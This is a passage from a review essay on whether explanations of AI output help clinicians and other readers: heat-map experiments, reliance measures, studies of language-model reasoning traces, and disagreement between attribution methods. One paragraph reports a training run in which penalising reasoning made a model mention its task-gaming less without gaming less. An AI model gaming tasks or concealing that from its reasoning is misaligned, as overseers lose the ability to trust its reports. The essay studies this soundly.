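The boxes significantly improved accuracy when the advice was correct. Accuracy was slightly lower with the boxes when the advice was wrong, but this difference was not significant, and the researchers warn that they may have had too few such cases to detect one. The type of explanation mattered far less than whether the advice was right.

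People made the explanations, so the experiment isolates the effect of plausible-looking explanations from the technical faults of saliency methods. But a hand-drawn box also contains medical knowledge. Its advantage was large when the advice correctly identified a rib fracture: accuracy was 64% with a box and 46% with an example image. A box around a broken rib shows the physician where to look, even without a model. Some of the benefit therefore probably came from information about the patient rather than insight into the model. A saliency map could give the same help only if it marked the fracture as precisely.

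In the experiment, boxes worked better than example images when the advice was correct, but no group saw advice without an explanation. The experiment therefore can't show whether either type of explanation improved on plain advice, or how much of the error with wrong advice was due to the explanations.

The researchers also proposed a measure called "simple trust", which is how quickly a physician's final diagnosis moves towards or away from the AI's advice. Quick agreement scores highly positive, quick disagreement scores strongly negative, and slow decisions of either kind score near zero. A physician who fully adopts the advice after ten seconds scores twice as high as one who takes twenty. Boxes produced more simple trust than example images, whether the advice was correct or wrong.

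The researchers describe simple trust as "reliance without verification". If that is right, this is fairly direct evidence that a plausible picture makes people check less carefully. But physicians may also be faster with boxes because they can check a box at a glance, while comparing two X-rays takes longer, so even a careful reader would tend to score higher with boxes. The measure also concerns agreement with the advice, and the researchers did not ask the physicians whether they believed that the boxes showed how the tool had reached its answer.

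The type of explanation changed the clinicians' accuracy and speed, but it made no significant difference to their own ratings of how useful the advice was or how confident they were in their diagnoses. A developer relying on a satisfaction survey would have missed both effects.

When the advice was correct, boxes helped non-radiologists only if the tool reported high confidence, and helped radiologists only if it reported low confidence. The researchers suggest that boxes shown with high confidence easily swayed non-radiologists, while radiologists were especially sceptical of example images shown with low confidence. However, the researchers had also drawn tighter boxes and picked more typical examples for the high-confidence cases, so the explanations varied along with the stated percentage.

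### Heat maps compared with advice alone

Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, did include a group without explanations. They asked 92 radiologists to grade each breast in 15 mammograms on the standard scale for suspicion of cancer. The suggestions, which participants believed came from a real AI, were wrong for eight of the 30 breasts. One group could see only the suggestions. A second could also open a heat map that a senior radiologist had drawn, and a third could open the heat map and a bar chart showing how features such as shape and density had supposedly contributed to the suggestion. Four more groups had all the explanations, and three of these first watched a video that presented AI favourably, critically or both.

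Across all the groups, radiologists graded 78% of breasts correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. Their errors did not differ significantly between the three explanation groups. They opened the heat maps in 83% of the cases where they could, often before they had seen the AI's suggestion. Inattention is therefore a less convincing reason for the result here than in Jabbour's experiment, although the maps stayed open for only 13% of the examination time. The researchers call the study a pilot, and with 92 people in seven groups, it could easily have missed a modest effect.

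Their overall figures also show why average accuracy is a poor measure of reliance. The radiologists graded 64% of breasts correctly, and they would have reached 73% by copying every AI suggestion. If a heat map had led them to do so, their average would have risen, but they would have made all eight of the AI's errors.

*Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation* (Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, 2024) tested maps from a real model, unlike the Johns Hopkins experiment, which tested plausible explanations with no model behind them. The researchers asked 35 neurosurgeons and trainees to read up to 25 brain scans and distinguish glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade of a type of brain tumour, from lower grades. They used SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image, because it reflected this model's decisions most truthfully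 of the 16 explanation methods they had compared.

The doctors judged each scan on their own, then could revise their answer after seeing the AI's prediction and again after seeing the map. Their average accuracy was 82.5% on their own, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the map as well. Only the first increase was significant. The AI itself was right on 88% of the scans, so the doctors ended up about as accurate as the AI. They changed their answers only when they disagreed with it.

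Ud Din and colleagues add that 31% of the changes prompted by the maps were wrong. The doctors made roughly 760 readings, so a gain of 0.8 points is about six extra correct answers. That would fit 16 changes, 11 for the better and five for the worse. By this arithmetic, the maps changed about one decision in 50 and usually improved it, but there were too few changes to say much about whether maps help or harm.

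Jin and colleagues attribute the null result to the maps' lack of explicit reasons and descriptions of clinical features, without which the maps could not help a doctor recognise a mistaken prediction. This is the interpretability gap again, even though the researchers had done what they could to make the location faithful. The doctors also rated how well each map agreed with their own judgement, on a scale from 0 to 10. The map for one correct prediction scored 3.1, while the map for a supposedly wrong one scored 6.7, although the researchers raise an issue with that scan's label. Anyone who used agreement with the map to judge whether a prediction was correct would have been wrong about the first scan and perhaps the second.

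Because the order was fixed, each doctor had already answered twice before seeing the map. The study therefore tests whether a map can correct an opinion the doctor has already formed. It provides less evidence about what happens when the map and prediction appear together, as they would on most hospital screens. The prediction was wrong for only three of the 25 scans, so there were also few errors for a map to correct.

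### Why clinicians respond differently

An average effect near zero can hide large effects in opposite directions. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images of the head. Each clinician judged 65 images in each of three stages, at least a day apart. They worked alone in the first stage, saw a model's estimates in the second, and in the third also saw explanations (heat maps and similar images from the training data). Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimates, and then to 14.3 with the explanations, but the second drop was not significant.

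Nicolson and colleagues treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. They measure reliance with a quantity called weight of advice:

weight of advice = (first estimate − revised estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate)

A weight of 0 means the model's estimate had no effect, and 1 means the sonographer adopted it completely. If a sonographer says 20 weeks, sees the model's estimate of 24 and moves to 23, the weight is 3/4. The average weight was 0.65 without explanations and 0.71 with them, again not a significant difference.

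To judge whether the clinician was right to move, which weight of advice does not show, the researchers compare the model's error with the error of the clinician's first estimate. Moving towards the model counts as over-reliance if the model was less accurate, and failing to move counts as under-reliance if it was more accurate. Suppose the true age in the example is 21 weeks. The sonographer was off by one week and the model by three, so any move towards 24 is over-reliance, even a move to exactly 21. This is because the definition judges whether the clinician had good grounds to follow the model, not whether the new estimate was better.

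Once they had explanations, the clinicians more often relied on the model too little than too much. The model's average error was 9.4 days, far below theirs, so they usually lost accuracy by ignoring it. One clinician agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, and reported that seeing which parts of the image the model used had increased their trust. That clinician's average error fell by 7.1 days. Another wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought" and stopped opening the predictions. This clinician's agreement with the model dropped from 97% to 69%, and their average error rose by 4.4 days.

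The first clinician benefited because the model was good. The same increase in agreement with Jabbour's biased model would have been very harmful, and nothing in the clinician's comment suggests that the explanations would have prevented it.

Six clinicians improved with explanations and four got worse, though four of the ten changes were about a day or less. Nothing the researchers knew about the clinicians beforehand, including age and experience, predicted who would benefit. Those who afterwards called the explanations helpful had tended to improve. Some of this variation may be due to chance or practice, because the study had ten participants and no group that repeated the task without explanations. The task was also unfamiliar, since sonographers normally determine fetal age by measuring structures, not by eye.

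### What the reviews count

Across Ud Din and colleagues' 51 studies, explanations had good results on most outcomes. They increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that explicitly measured it, and clinicians found them useful in 20 of 22. Diagnostic decisions improved in 23 of 34. Only six studies explicitly tested safety, meaning whether explanations keep clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two found positive effects, two found negative effects, one found mixed effects, and one found no effect.

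The figure for diagnostic decisions overstates the benefit of explanations. The reviewers count the neurosurgeons' improvement from 82.5% to 88.5% as a positive example, but nearly all of it came from the AI's prediction, before any map appeared. Other studies in the count may have the same problem, because the reviewers included studies that compared explained AI with no AI as well as studies that compared it with unexplained AI. The studies were also small, with a median of ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated only eight at low risk of bias.

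Those eight include some of the less favourable results. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2025) gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of an AI's breast cancer predictions, from a confidence score to maps of the tumour's location. More detail made the output harder to understand and lowered diagnostic accuracy, while trust stayed about the same. Carlile and colleagues (2020) put a model with Grad-CAM maps into an emergency department during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the 45 participating physicians did not change their diagnoses. Liu and colleagues (2025), also working in real clinics, did report a significant improvement across three centres in grading narrowed neck arteries with a real-time explainable system, though the review does not separate the effect of the explanations from that of the AI's advice.

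Ud Din and colleagues write that the field has no randomised controlled trials, but their search evidently missed Jabbour's experiment, which randomised clinicians to see heat maps or not. The Johns Hopkins experiment is also not among the 51 studies they reviewed. Jabbour's results would have supported the review's conclusion that heat maps do little to keep clinicians from following wrong predictions.

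Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, covered a wider range of medical tasks but required at least 30 participants per study. Thirteen of their 45 studies examined how explanations affected performance. Five found an improvement, six no effect, and two a decline compared with unexplained AI. Jabbour's experiment is one of the six. One of the five appears to be the Johns Hopkins experiment, which compared two types of explanation and so can't show that either is better than no explanation. The count also gives every study the same weight, whatever its size, and covers studies of any feature meant to clarify the AI's advice, not just heat maps.

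Few studies in either review come close to measuring over-trust in the explanation itself. Ud Din and colleagues describe one in which 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood six types of explanation output. In another, by Gallée and colleagues (2024), explanations based on typical examples and named features made six clinicians more confident in the model's incorrect predictions as well as its correct ones. Neither study shows that a false sense of understanding leads to misplaced confidence in the model's advice.

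### When an explanation exposes a mistake

Some explanations help clinicians resist bad advice. Jackson and colleagues found two studies in which explanations of incorrect advice lowered clinicians' trust in the AI or their understanding of it, and two in which explanations made clinicians more willing to accept correct advice. But explanations made people more likely to accept wrong advice in three studies, including one of the two in which they increased acceptance of correct advice. Another of the three appears to be the Johns Hopkins experiment, where the difference in accuracy with wrong advice was not significant. The reviewers conclude that developers should aim for "appropriate trust", which rises and falls with the quality of the advice, rather than simply more trust.

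*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, from 2024, did find an improvement in accuracy, but the researchers used only cases in which the advice was correct. They acknowledge that wrong advice could have impaired performance. Until someone tests that, we can't tell from the result whether the explanations were helpful or merely persuasive.

Both positive safety results in the review by Ud Din and colleagues came from designs meant to make clinicians reconsider. One showed evidence for and against a diagnosis side by side, and the other showed similar past cases instead of a heat map. The studies had only 10 and 16 participants, but they suggest that clinicians are more likely to notice an error when an explanation gives them an alternative to weigh. A heat map shows support for one answer, so clinicians have to think of the others themselves.

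In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues (2026) studied how radiologists use explanations to find errors. Ten radiologists each judged how far lung cancer had spread in three cases, with three kinds of explanation: heat maps, plots of features the AI had supposedly learned, and decision trees that set out its logic. A consultant radiologist had prepared the AI's recommendations and explanations, and the researchers altered one recommendation per participant to create a disagreement. The heat maps helped participants spot errors in which lesions the AI had detected, while the decision trees helped them spot subtler errors in how it had classified those lesions.

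After seeing the explanations, participants changed only one staging decision. This isn't necessarily a failure, since someone who had already rejected a wrong recommendation had no reason to change their decision. In most cases, participants said they would be more likely to adopt a system with explanations than one without. But all ten participants are among the paper's authors, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence. The test of usefulness was also lenient, because it compared their ratings with the lowest point on a five-point scale.

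The feature plots showed that the AI supposedly relied on an oversimplified rule, the distance of a lesion from the main tumour. An explanation should reveal this kind of fault, but in the interviews participants often blamed the explanation for the flaw in the AI's logic, and most ranked the feature plots last. Six of the ten preferred the heat maps, which were easy to use and resembled their normal way of looking for lesions, but showed little about how the AI had reached its staging decision.

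## Trust in the reasons that language models write

Many reviewers now get a model's reasons in words. A language model that can read images might label the pneumonia film and add, "The cloudy patch in the lower right lung suggests infection." This leaves the reader much less to fill in than a heat map does, because the sentence distinguishes the patch from the ribs, blood vessels and film grain around it and gives the reason it counts towards pneumonia.

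But the sentence contains two claims. The first is that the patient has a cloudy patch of a kind that suggests infection. The second, usually implied, is that the model answered "pneumonia" because of that patch. A radiologist can check the first claim against the film but not the second, because a model that had responded to the hospital's metal marker could produce the same sentence. Like a heat map, a fluent reason can be plausible without being faithful. It may also be harder to doubt, since an occlusion map of that model would at least have marked the corner of the film where the marker appears.

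Doctors want language models to give reasons for their diagnoses. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), a study of diagnosis with language models, found that doctors' scepticism often arose because they could not see what evidence had led to the model's conclusion.

### Traces, summaries and explanations written afterwards

A reasoning trace is the text that a model generates before its final answer. Much of it reads like someone thinking aloud, with plans, doubts and corrections. The model generates each new piece of text from everything before it, so the trace can affect the answer, and models that write one tend to be more accurate. Even so, the answer may not depend on the reasons a person would find in the trace.

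Most users never see the full trace. According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic instead show what seems to be a summary. Even an accurate summary inherits any unfaithfulness in the trace.

An explanation written after the answer takes that answer as given and justifies it. It may even come from a different model, which has no record of how the first one reached the answer. Babic and colleagues' charge of ersatz understanding fits such explanations much better than a gradient map.

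Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, call the reasons a model gives for its own output "self-explanations", and consider them highly plausible but "questionably faithful". They are plausible partly because developers train models to be coherent and helpful, and because models tend to agree with the people they talk to. Their faithfulness is in doubt because a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to information about how that process worked. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer it was meant to explain. A persuasive explanation may therefore accompany a wrong answer, and even a faithful one may be an accurate account of bad reasoning.

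Training can widen the gap between the reasons a model writes and what it does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026, quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*) describes a training run that included a penalty on written reasoning. The penalty made the model mention its ways of gaming the task less often, but there was no sign that it gamed the task less.

Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that people treat self-explanations as arguments to weigh rather than as records of how the model decided. This works for judging the claim about the patient, since an argument can be good whatever produced it. But it is hard to reconcile with their view that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. A radiologist who confirms the cloudy patch on the film has good grounds for diagnosing pneumonia even if the model relied on the marker, but would have no grounds for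 trusting the model with the next film.

### Can readers tell what a trace depends on?

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which sentences in a reasoning trace influenced later ones. They took traces from two models solving school maths problems, deleted one sentence at a time, and had the model rewrite a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, it depended on the deleted one. They then asked 80 people with university degrees to pick the influential sentence from four candidates, across 50 questions.

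In one problem, a man runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the trace reaches the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters." The candidate sentence that influenced this one was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that candidate, the model began a different sentence. Readers might instead expect "Each sprint is 60 meters" to depend on the sentence that restates the problem.

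Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, against 25% for guessing, and none reached 50%. A scientific background, a higher degree or familiarity with AI made no significant difference. Even on the 25 questions where at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, that choice was right only 40% of the time. The model that produced the trace made more difference, with accuracy at 37.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% for Qwen-3.

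Deleting "let me break this down" changed what the model wrote next, but the study did not test whether it changed the solution to the problem. Readers may be better at telling which steps the final answer needs. Still, readers who assume that each sentence in a trace follows from the relevant facts before it will often be wrong about how the model produced the trace.

### The false-trust experiment

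Palod and colleagues studied whether written reasons help people catch wrong answers. They recruited 125 high school graduates online and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. They wanted people who could follow an explanation but not check the answer themselves. Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned an extra 25 cents for every correct judgement. Four of the problems were the same for everyone.

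The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups also saw one of four texts, which were the full trace, a second model's summary of the trace, an explanation of why the answer was correct, and reasons for and against the answer. A third model wrote the last two from only the problem and the answer. For the explanation, the researchers instructed it to say why the answer was correct, even when the answer was wrong.

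| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | not asked |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Reasons for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Reasons for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

People accepted wrong answers least often when they saw reasons for and against, and most often when they saw one-sided reasons. These differences are uncertain, however, because each percentage for wrong answers comes from about 100 judgements. The gap between no explanation and reasons on both sides is roughly seven judgements, which could easily be chance, and the paper reports no significance tests.

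Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations make people accept answers whether or not the answers are correct. Their figures support this better for one-sided explanations than for traces. People who saw traces accepted many more right answers than people who saw no explanation, but about the same share of wrong ones. Overall, they judged answers correctly 60.4% of the time, the same as people who saw reasons both for and against the answer. The researchers also say that giving reasons for and against was the only format that led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than showing the answer alone, but summaries did so too, by smaller margins.

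The researchers' measure of "false trust", the share of wrong answers among those a participant judged correct, complicates the findings further. This share was highest with no explanation, at 47.3%, and lowest with both sides, at 40.9%. Palod and colleagues attribute the high baseline to participants' limited knowledge. But participants in all five groups had limited knowledge by design, so every kind of explanation reduced false trust slightly.

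The helpfulness ratings are stronger evidence against trusting written reasons. Participants answered a yes-or-no question about whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 56.5% of the traces, which came from the model that produced the answer, and for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, whose writer had not seen how the model derived the answer. This comes close to measuring over-trust in an explanation directly, which most of the clinical experiments with images did not do. Some participants may have taken the question to mean "did this help you see how one gets this answer?", and a tidy solution does that better than a long trace full of false starts. Even so, a developer who used these ratings to choose what to show users would pick the text that had the weakest connection to the model's reasoning and led people to accept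 the most wrong answers.

An unconvincing trace could be useful. Participants accepted the answer 86.7% of the time when they rated the trace helpful and 35.6% of the time when they rated it unhelpful, but their judgements were correct more often in the second case (66.7%, compared with 55.8%). Confusion in the trace may have served as a warning. Participants rarely found one-sided explanations unhelpful, and when they did, their judgements were no better than chance.

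### Agreement with the answer and missed errors

People in the experiment by Palod and colleagues mostly could not work out the answer they had to judge. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied questions on which almost everyone has an opinion. They used 400 moral scenarios, each with a picture and a short text, and had a model reason to a verdict of acceptable or unacceptable. They left some of the reasoning intact and planted one kind of error in the rest, by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. Each of 800 online workers read one case, said whether the reasoning contained an error, and then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system.

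Readers flagged 69.0% of the contradictions and 66.3% of the invented details, but only 39.4% of the omissions. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound cases, so some of their detections must have been lucky. The omissions are especially worrying because Park and colleagues found that they were the most common fault in reasoning from six current models. Readers can still see the rest of the film when they use a heat map, but they can't tell from a paragraph that it has left out a finding. Some readers may have thought the missing step was too obvious to state, which is sometimes a reasonable judgment.

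People who agreed more with the verdict were less likely to report an error (a correlation of −0.29), and the correlation between trust and reporting an error was stronger (−0.45). As Park and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment can't establish that agreement makes people stop checking. Participants answered the question about errors first, so finding a flaw may have lowered their agreement with the verdict. The clearer result is that average trust among people who missed a planted error was 3.12 on a seven-point scale, almost the same as the 3.23 for sound reasoning, while people who reported an error gave 1.99.

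Participants reported errors in 40.5% of cases when phrases such as "without doubt" were added, compared with 47.0% for neutral wording and 50.4% for hedged wording. Their ratings of agreement and trust hardly changed, so the ratings alone would not have revealed this effect.

### Would expert reviewers do better?

None of these three experiments recruited people for their expertise in the subject. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a doctor may spot flawed or invented content in a medical explanation that a layperson finds convincing. They do not test this, but it is reasonable for the explanation's claim about the patient. Medical training does not help in the same way with the explanation's claim about the model. A radiologist probably has no better idea than Levy's participants which sentences in a trace influenced the diagnosis. Doctors also cannot settle the matter by asking the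 model several times. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), which tested models on 150 medical exam questions, warns that consistent answers can hide reasoning that differs or that the model made up afterwards.

Palod and colleagues' results weakly suggest that the best format depends on how much people already know. Among participants who said they knew the answer immediately, those who saw only the model's answer judged it correctly 80.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who saw reasons for and against. Among participants who thought they might solve the problem given time, the figures were 47.4% with the answer alone and 64.0% with reasons for and against. The first group was probably small, and its members' expertise was self-reported.

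The best evidence from experts is more favourable to written reasons. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI, and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Both differences were significant.

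The researchers believe that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors, but their figures give little support to this. When the model was wrong, radiologists with step-by-step reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis in 30.4% of cases, and those with the plain answer did so in 25.0% to 30.6%, depending on whether the brief explanation was correct. Some of the gain may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right on 80% of the cases when it reasoned step by step and on 75% when it did not. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this, but not in a comparison limited to cases where the advice was equally good or bad in every format. The reasoning may also have drawn attention to findings in the scan, as a box around a broken rib does.

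A third format, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, did badly. Radiologists gave the same wrong answer as the top of the list in 63.3% of cases when its explanation was correct and 80.0% when it was not. This does not necessarily contradict the result for reasons on both sides, because the list argued for every candidate and against none. The radiologists also faced different errors, since the list's top diagnosis was wrong on seven cases, compared with four for step-by-step reasoning.

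Experts can also mistakenly think that evidence supports a model's answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians in dermatology a model's answers with passages from medical sources in place of written reasoning. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they thought no passage supported the model, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. They judged the passages after seeing the model's answer, so those already inclined to change their minds may have been more likely to see support in them.

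Experience seems to reduce over-reliance without removing it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. None of the studies in the review directly tested whether fluent, confident language makes over-reliance worse.

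## Why one prediction has several correct attributions

One prediction can have several attributions that are all correct by the rules of their own methods, as the different occlusion and Shapley scores for the lung and the marker showed. This is called explanation multiplicity, and it can occur in a model with just two inputs. It is a further difficulty even for readers who conclude from each explanation only what it supports.

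### An alarm that needs only one of two cues

Suppose the pneumonia classifier has learned a very simple rule. It raises the alarm if the film shows an opacity, which is a cloudy patch in the lung, or if the film carries the hospital's marker. Let a be 1 when the opacity is present and 0 when it is absent, and let b do the same for the marker. The output is:

f(a, b) = a + b − ab

The film on the screen has both cues, so a = b = 1, and subtracting ab keeps the output at 1.

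The gradient with respect to a is 1 − b, which is 0 because the marker is present (b = 1). The gradient with respect to b is 1 − a, which is also 0, so a gradient map of this film would be blank.

Occlusion, which removes one cue at a time, gives the same numbers for a different reason. The output is f(0, 1) = 1 without the opacity and f(1, 0) = 1 without the marker, so the drop is 1 − 1 = 0 in both cases.

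With a baseline of 0, the Shapley calculation starts with both cues absent and an output of 0. Adding the opacity first raises the output to 1. Adding it after the marker changes nothing, because the output is already 1. The opacity's Shapley value is the average of these two effects, 0.5, and the same calculation gives the marker 0.5.

With a baseline of 0.5, the starting output is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75. Adding the opacity first gives f(1, 0.5) = 1, a rise of 0.25, and adding it second still changes nothing. The average is 0.125 for each cue.

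| Method | Opacity | Marker | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | A tiny change to either cue would not move the output |
| Removing one cue | 0 | 0 | Neither cue was necessary |
| Shapley, baseline 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | The cues share the rise from 0 to 1 equally |
| Shapley, baseline 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | The cues share the rise from 0.75 to 1 equally |

In this formula, an opacity of 0.5 gives the same result as averaging over films in which each cue is present half the time, independently of the other. The alarm goes off in three in four of those films, which leaves little to attribute to the two cues.

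The opacity alone was enough to raise the alarm on this film, because f(1, 0) = 1, and so was the marker, because f(0, 1) = 1. A reviewer who hears only that the opacity was enough will probably conclude that the model found the disease, and may approve it. The next patient has healthy lungs and a film with the marker, and the alarm goes off. What the reviewer heard was true, but it left out that the marker alone also triggers the alarm. Removing the marker from the first film would not have exposed the problem either, because the opacity would have kept the output at 1. A counterfactual explanation, which describes how an input would have to change for the output to change, would have to remove both cues.

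The Shapley values at least give the marker a nonzero score, but they can't distinguish this model from one that needs both cues, g(a, b) = ab. With a baseline of 0, each cue in that model adds 0 when it comes first and 1 when it comes second, so the scores are again 0.5 and 0.5, even though the marker alone has no effect on the output. Removing one cue at a time does distinguish the two models, because it gives scores of 1 and 1 for the model that needs both.

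The attributions in the table differ because the methods and baselines differ. Attributions can also change when someone reruns the same method on the same model, or applies it to another equally accurate model. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (Müller, Toborek et al., 2023) treats these as separate comparisons. The distinction matters because a rerun may differ only through noise, whereas a different model may base its prediction on different features.

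### Different methods applied to one model

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at technology and finance companies who explain models as part of their work. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Twenty-four thought the scores could not be compared because each method has its own scale. They instead compared which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction. One data scientist had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

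The researchers turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest is feature agreement, the overlap between the k highest-scoring features of two explanations:

feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it holds the same position in both lists. Sign agreement counts it only if it has the same sign in both, and signed rank agreement requires both conditions. The other two measures, which apply to any set of features the user chooses, are the correlation between the two rankings and the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order. Suppose one explanation of a loan refusal lists debt, income and age, in that order, and another lists income, debt and savings. Two of the three features match, so feature agreement is 2/3. Neither of those two holds the same position in both lists, so rank agreement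 is 0.

Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods: the gradient, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, gradient × input, LIME and KernelSHAP. Gradient × input multiplies each gradient by the feature's value. LIME fits a simple linear model to the original model's outputs for altered copies of the input, and KernelSHAP is a form of SHAP. The researchers used enough samples for the results to settle, so noise should account for little of the disagreement.

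On a neural network that predicted risk scores for criminal defendants from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of attribution methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants, meaning that features one method ranked high tended to be ranked low by the other. Agreement was worse on news articles, where each word is a feature. Among the top 11 words, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs.

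For photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole regions, and their rankings correlated at 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels, and their rankings correlated at only 0.001. The regions came from outlines of the objects in each photograph, so there were probably few to rank, which makes agreement easier. But the four methods also differ in what they compute, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference in agreement comes from using regions instead of pixels.

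On the defendants' data, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. The linear model f = 3x₁ + x₂ shows why. With x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 5, its output is 8. The gradient ranks x₁ first (3 against 1), while gradient × input ranks x₂ first (5 against 3). Both rankings are right, because raising x₁ by one unit would change the output more, but x₂ contributed more of the 8. SmoothGrad matches the gradient because it averages gradients that are the same everywhere in this model, and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero matches gradient × input. The methods can therefore disagree even when the model's weights are easy to read and neither method is faulty.

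Shapley values also come in different versions. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement between feature-based explanations to how a method fills in missing features and how it counts interactions. In the opacity-or-marker model, the interaction is the term −ab. With a baseline of 0, removing one cue at a time assigns all of this term to each cue, so each cue gets 1 − 1 = 0. Shapley values assign half of it to each, so each cue gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

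The method of filling in missing features affects the attributions even when features don't interact. Suppose a model uses only the marker, and half of a hospital's films have both the marker and the opacity, while the other half have neither. For a film with both, one version of Shapley values fills in the marker without regard to the opacity, and gives the marker 0.5 and the opacity 0. The other version fills in the marker as it usually appears alongside the known features, so seeing the opacity implies the marker, and each cue gets 0.25. A developer looking for shortcuts would want the first pair of numbers, because the model ignores the opacity. The second pair describes what can be inferred from each cue about the model's output in this hospital. That is also reasonable to want to know, but it can hide how heavily the model relies on the marker.

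### How practitioners choose between methods

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed each of 25 people, about half academics and half from industry, five pairs of explanations for the network trained on defendants' data. For each pair of methods, the researchers had picked the defendant for whom the two rankings agreed best. Even so, in 68% of responses, participants judged that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed.

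Participants who saw any disagreement then said which explanation they would rely on, and in 38% of cases they answered "it depends". When KernelSHAP was one of the two options, they chose it 66.7% of the time, while they chose gradient × input only 7.0% of the time. Of the reasons they gave, 33% concerned the method's theory or publication date, 32% concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition, and 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

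A method's theory is a good reason to choose it if the theory fits what the user wants to know, but a recent publication date is not. Choosing by intuition is riskier, because it favours whichever explanation seems most plausible. But intuition can also make users suspicious. One participant noticed that gradient × input gave weight only to sensitive features such as age and race, and thought this might indicate bias in the data.

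The paper's finding that 86% of responses showed practitioners using arbitrary rules or not knowing how to resolve disagreements comes from only 14 participants, all of whom had met the problem in their own work. Seven used personal rules, such as picking a favourite algorithm or the one with the best documentation, five had no solution, and two suggested measuring faithfulness. In the abstract of the journal version, Krishna and colleagues (2024) drop the percentage and report that practitioners often use "ad hoc heuristics", a claim the data support better.

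### One method run again

Settling on a single method does not guarantee a single answer. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, studied what happens when someone runs SHAP more than once. They fix the dataset, the task, the type of model, the explanation method and the case. If φ and φ′ are the attributions from two independent runs, they say that multiplicity is present when:

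Pr[δ(φ, φ′) > τ] ≥ α

Here δ measures how much the two attributions disagree, τ is a threshold for that disagreement, and α is how often disagreement between runs must exceed τ. Hwang and colleagues use "explanation multiplicity" only for disagreement between repeated runs of the same method. Their definition also lets the model vary, because a run can include retraining it.

To separate the two causes, the researchers used two random seeds, numbers that make a computer's random choices repeatable. One seed controlled the training of the model. The other controlled the background sample, a set of 100 cases from the training data that SHAP uses to fill in missing features. Many official SHAP tutorials use the same sample size. The researchers varied one seed across five runs while holding the other fixed, then compared all ten pairs of runs. They did this for four datasets, covering income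 in Virginia, diabetes and two kinds of credit risk, and for five types of model, from decision trees to a transformer for tabular data.

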